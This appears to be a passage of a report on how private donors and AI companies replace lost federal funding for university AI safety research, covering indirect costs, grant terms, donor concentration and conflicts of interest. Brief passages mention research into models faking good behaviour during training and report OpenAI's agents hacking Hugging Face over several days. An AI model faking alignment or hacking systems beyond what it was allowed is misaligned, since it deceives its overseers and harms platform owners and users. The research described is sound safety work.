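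Donors have practical reasons to prefer independent organisations. A nonprofit can pay full-time researchers more than a university does, and doesn't need to fit its work around teaching. Coefficient also has too few staff to assess proposals for all the money it has available. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, predicted that one new grantmaker would direct over $30 million in the first year. According to the post, Coefficient had closed one open call so that its staff could focus on finding founders for new organisations. A grantmaker would have to approve 60 university awards of $500,000 each to direct $30 million in a year.

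Nonprofits can also take over some of the training that universities provide. MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, began as a side project by students connected with Stanford, with five fellows and a $250,000 grant. It now runs several cohorts a year and says more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. This partly answers the worry that fewer PhD places would leave safety teams without recruits. But a short programme can't teach everything a doctorate does, and many MATS applicants may already have learned to do research at a university.

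### Why a smaller grant can cover the same research

Indirect costs make federal and private money harder to compare. If a project needs $400,000 for students, travel and computing, and the university can charge its indirect cost rate on all of it, the total the university receives varies greatly depending on the funder.

| Indirect cost rate | For the project | For the university's shared expenses | Total |
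|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, a possible federal rate | $400,000 | $220,000 | $620,000 |
| 15%, the cap NSF tried to impose | $400,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| 10%, the donors' limit | $400,000 | $40,000 | $440,000 |

The 10% row matches donors' actual limits on indirect costs. Coefficient's 2025 call set that limit, and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call requires indirect costs to be "at or below 10%". The same limit applies to a $10 million programme on the risks of many AI agents interacting, advertised to University at Albany researchers in *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The main open calls for academic AI safety research pay less than the 15% cap Kyunghyun Cho feared, although he had said that foundations and companies often pay the federal rate.

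A donor who gives $440,000 in place of a $620,000 federal grant therefore replaces everything the professor lost but leaves the university with $180,000 less for shared costs. If the university charges nothing on gifts, Coefficient may let it take the money as a gift, which would leave even less for those costs.

The low rate also lets private money fund more research. With $620,000 to spend, a donor could fund about $564,000 of research at a 10% rate, 41% more than the government would get at 55%. But universities cover part of the cost of maintaining their buildings from their own funds and from the indirect costs on federal grants, so donors' projects partly depend on the funding they are supposed to replace. A university that lost many federal grants might become less willing to accept private grants at low rates.

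### Language models, robots and short grants

The donors' money is a poor match for much of the safety research that NSF funded. Most SLES projects concerned physical systems, whereas Coefficient's 2025 call accepted only projects that studied large language models or could plausibly help with them. Its 21 research areas included testing whether a model would fake good behaviour during training and whether its internal activity could reveal harmful plans. A control theorist who proves that a drone will stay within safe limits would have to change subject or argue convincingly that the mathematics applies to language models.

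Schmidt's 2026 call focuses on "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones. It covers research on why models learn the wrong goals, how to measure and correct this, and how to supervise systems that surpass their supervisors. Many of these topics would suit a researcher at CHAI, but the SLES projects with the strongest claim to replacement money are mostly outside the call's scope.

Researchers in robotics and autonomous driving have looked elsewhere. Peter Stone, for example, was considering the Lyda Hill Foundation and the Schmidt Family Foundation, which is separate from Schmidt Sciences. Finding private money can also take a lot of time. Deng described how Kirsten Schwarz, who studies soil pollution at UCLA, was trying to fund a large project with small foundation grants and coordinating with local nonprofits to avoid competing for the same money.

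Private grants are usually shorter than federal ones. Coefficient expected projects to last between six months and two years, and Schmidt offers one to three years, compared with three or four for SLES. Exceptions include the five-year grant Open Philanthropy gave CHAI in 2021.

Even with a three-year award, a professor may be unable to offer a postdoc a three-year contract. In Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), an applicant raised the problem of large awards paid as a series of conditional one-year gifts. Some universities won't sign a postdoc's contract until they have all the money for it, so a professor there could offer only one year at a time. NSF, by contrast, was shifting to setting aside the full cost of new grants at the start.

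Donors can be much faster than federal agencies. Coefficient promised to answer a 300-word summary within two weeks and aimed to decide on a full proposal in about two months. Twelve days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for the institute. A laboratory that has to pay a student next month may find a short grant now more useful than a longer one the following year.

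### Whether donors were responding to the cuts

The largest open programmes began too early to be a response to the terminations. Schmidt Sciences announced its 27 projects on 11 February 2025. Coefficient's call closed on 15 April, three days before NSF sent its first large batch of termination notices. Coefficient accepted late applications until July but held them to a higher standard, so researchers who lost grants in April could still apply, although the call was not meant for them.

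The funders' explanations also point to other causes. Coefficient's chief executive wrote that better AI models had made safety experiments more productive, and that a lack of money and talent had become the main obstacle to progress. In 2026, the organisation emphasised that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years. It also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use their money. The chief executive's letter does mention government cutbacks as a reason to give more, but those cutbacks were in development aid.

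None of the AI safety funders described here named the 2025 science cuts as its reason for giving more. Michael Belinsky, who leads the safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, came closest to blaming the government. He said in February 2025 that philanthropy, AI companies and the government had all underfunded the science of AI safety, but he was complaining about long-standing neglect.

Among science foundations, the Research Corporation chose grant recipients because they had lost federal money or were waiting for it, and the Kavli Foundation helped scientists whose funding had stopped. In a survey by the Science Philanthropy Alliance, nearly 80% of respondents were changing their grants or considering doing so because of shifts in federal funding.

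The donors' motives matter for estimating the damage, though they matter little to a student whose stipend now comes from Coefficient. If giving to AI safety would have grown just as fast without the cuts, then the cuts left the field with less money than it would otherwise have had, even in its richest year. The donors have not promised to cover future federal losses, so the growth in their giving so far is weak evidence that they would.

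### Dependence on a few donors

Researchers who replace NSF money with philanthropy depend on very few people. Coefficient accounts for about 75% of the 2025 giving in the table and 57% of what the six funders expected to give in 2026. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Giorgio Gratta, a Stanford physicist, told Physics Today that relying on "the goodwill of rich people" would be a step backwards for American science.

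A dominant donor can shape what a whole field studies. In its 2025 call, Coefficient starred its favourite research areas and advised applicants to avoid three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It acknowledged that these choices reflected what its evaluators knew about and were not an objective ranking. It has since reduced the number of people who must approve a typical grant to one besides the main investigator, which speeds up decisions but makes a single person's mistake or blind spot matter more. Oliver Habryka's complaint that government money distorts research could apply to private money too.

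Scientists may also have less protection when a private funder loses interest. University of California researchers went to court and got their NSF grants back, partly because the government has to justify ending a grant. A foundation usually doesn't have to explain why it chose not to renew one.

Coefficient has responded by seeking more donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before, although this figure covers all its causes, not just AI safety. Its team for working with donors grew from two people to ten. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes another approach, in which the fund's donor promises to match what a grantee raises elsewhere. However, in a discussion below the May 2026 recruitment post, a Coefficient grantmaker acknowledged that other donors'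 money was scarcer than Coefficient's.

New donors may not make funding much more stable if they all became rich in the same way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of giving, potentially $40 billion a year, to two stock-market listings. A fall in the value of AI companies could reduce many donors' wealth at once. University groups with federal, private and company money would be better able to survive that than groups that had lost their federal funding.

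### Company money for research on companies

AI companies pay for some of the academic research that is supposed to find problems with their products. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the programme. The AI Safety Fund, funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and private donors, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, the California Institute of Technology, received money for a system to detect biological threats.

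OpenAI says it contributed because no company can solve the hardest alignment problems alone. Its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said in a statement reproduced by Granted AI that independent teams needed to test different assumptions and approaches. The company also said its contribution would not influence which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The UK AI Security Institute selects the projects with outside reviewers, which gives researchers more distance from OpenAI than a direct grant would.

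The programme is not completely separate from the AI companies. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a British government announcement, names a Google DeepMind scientist among the programme's seven advisers. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, is also on OpenAI's board, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new $10M AI Safety Science program*. Kolter is an established AI safety researcher, and being an adviser does not mean that he chose the winners. But the field is small enough that the same people often do the research, advise the funders and help to govern the companies.

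Companies can also influence research without choosing projects. Schmidt's first programme offered its researchers access to OpenAI's models. A professor who needs that access for the next experiment may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company, even if nobody asks for changes. None of the announcements above includes an example of this, though self-censorship would be hard to detect.

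Philanthropy can pay for more independent scrutiny. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents carried out over several days. Coefficient funds Redwood and presented the investigation as a reason to be proud of the organisation. University researchers with private grants could do similar work if they had enough access to the evidence.

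### Fairness and misinformation research

AI safety donors offer the least to the researchers most likely to have lost NSF grants because of their subject. None of Coefficient's 21 research areas is about discrimination or misinformation. Casey Fiesler's work on AI literacy would not have qualified, and neither would most of UCLA's $9 million defence project on equitable AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a "Fairness Track", but it is unclear from the name alone whether it funded university research on biased AI systems.

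Coefficient defends its narrow focus by arguing that money should go where it will most reduce severe risks, and says it therefore expects to reject many good proposals. This is a reasonable way for a donor to set priorities, and fairness researchers can look for other donors. But billions of dollars for narrowly defined AI safety could still leave much of the lost trustworthy AI research unfunded.

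Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative by ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, fills part of the gap. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to Granted AI. The foundations began to coordinate their grants in autumn 2025. In May 2026, the initiative announced the first $18 million from its shared fund, under 4% of the $500 million, and planned a $10 million open call.

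One of its projects, a $3 million programme called AI Civics, will use public libraries to help people learn about AI and take part in decisions about it (Granted AI, 2026). The programme's aim is close to that of the NSF grant Fiesler lost. But the money supports Data & Society, a research nonprofit, and the Digital Public Library of America, so it doesn't pay for students in a university laboratory like hers.
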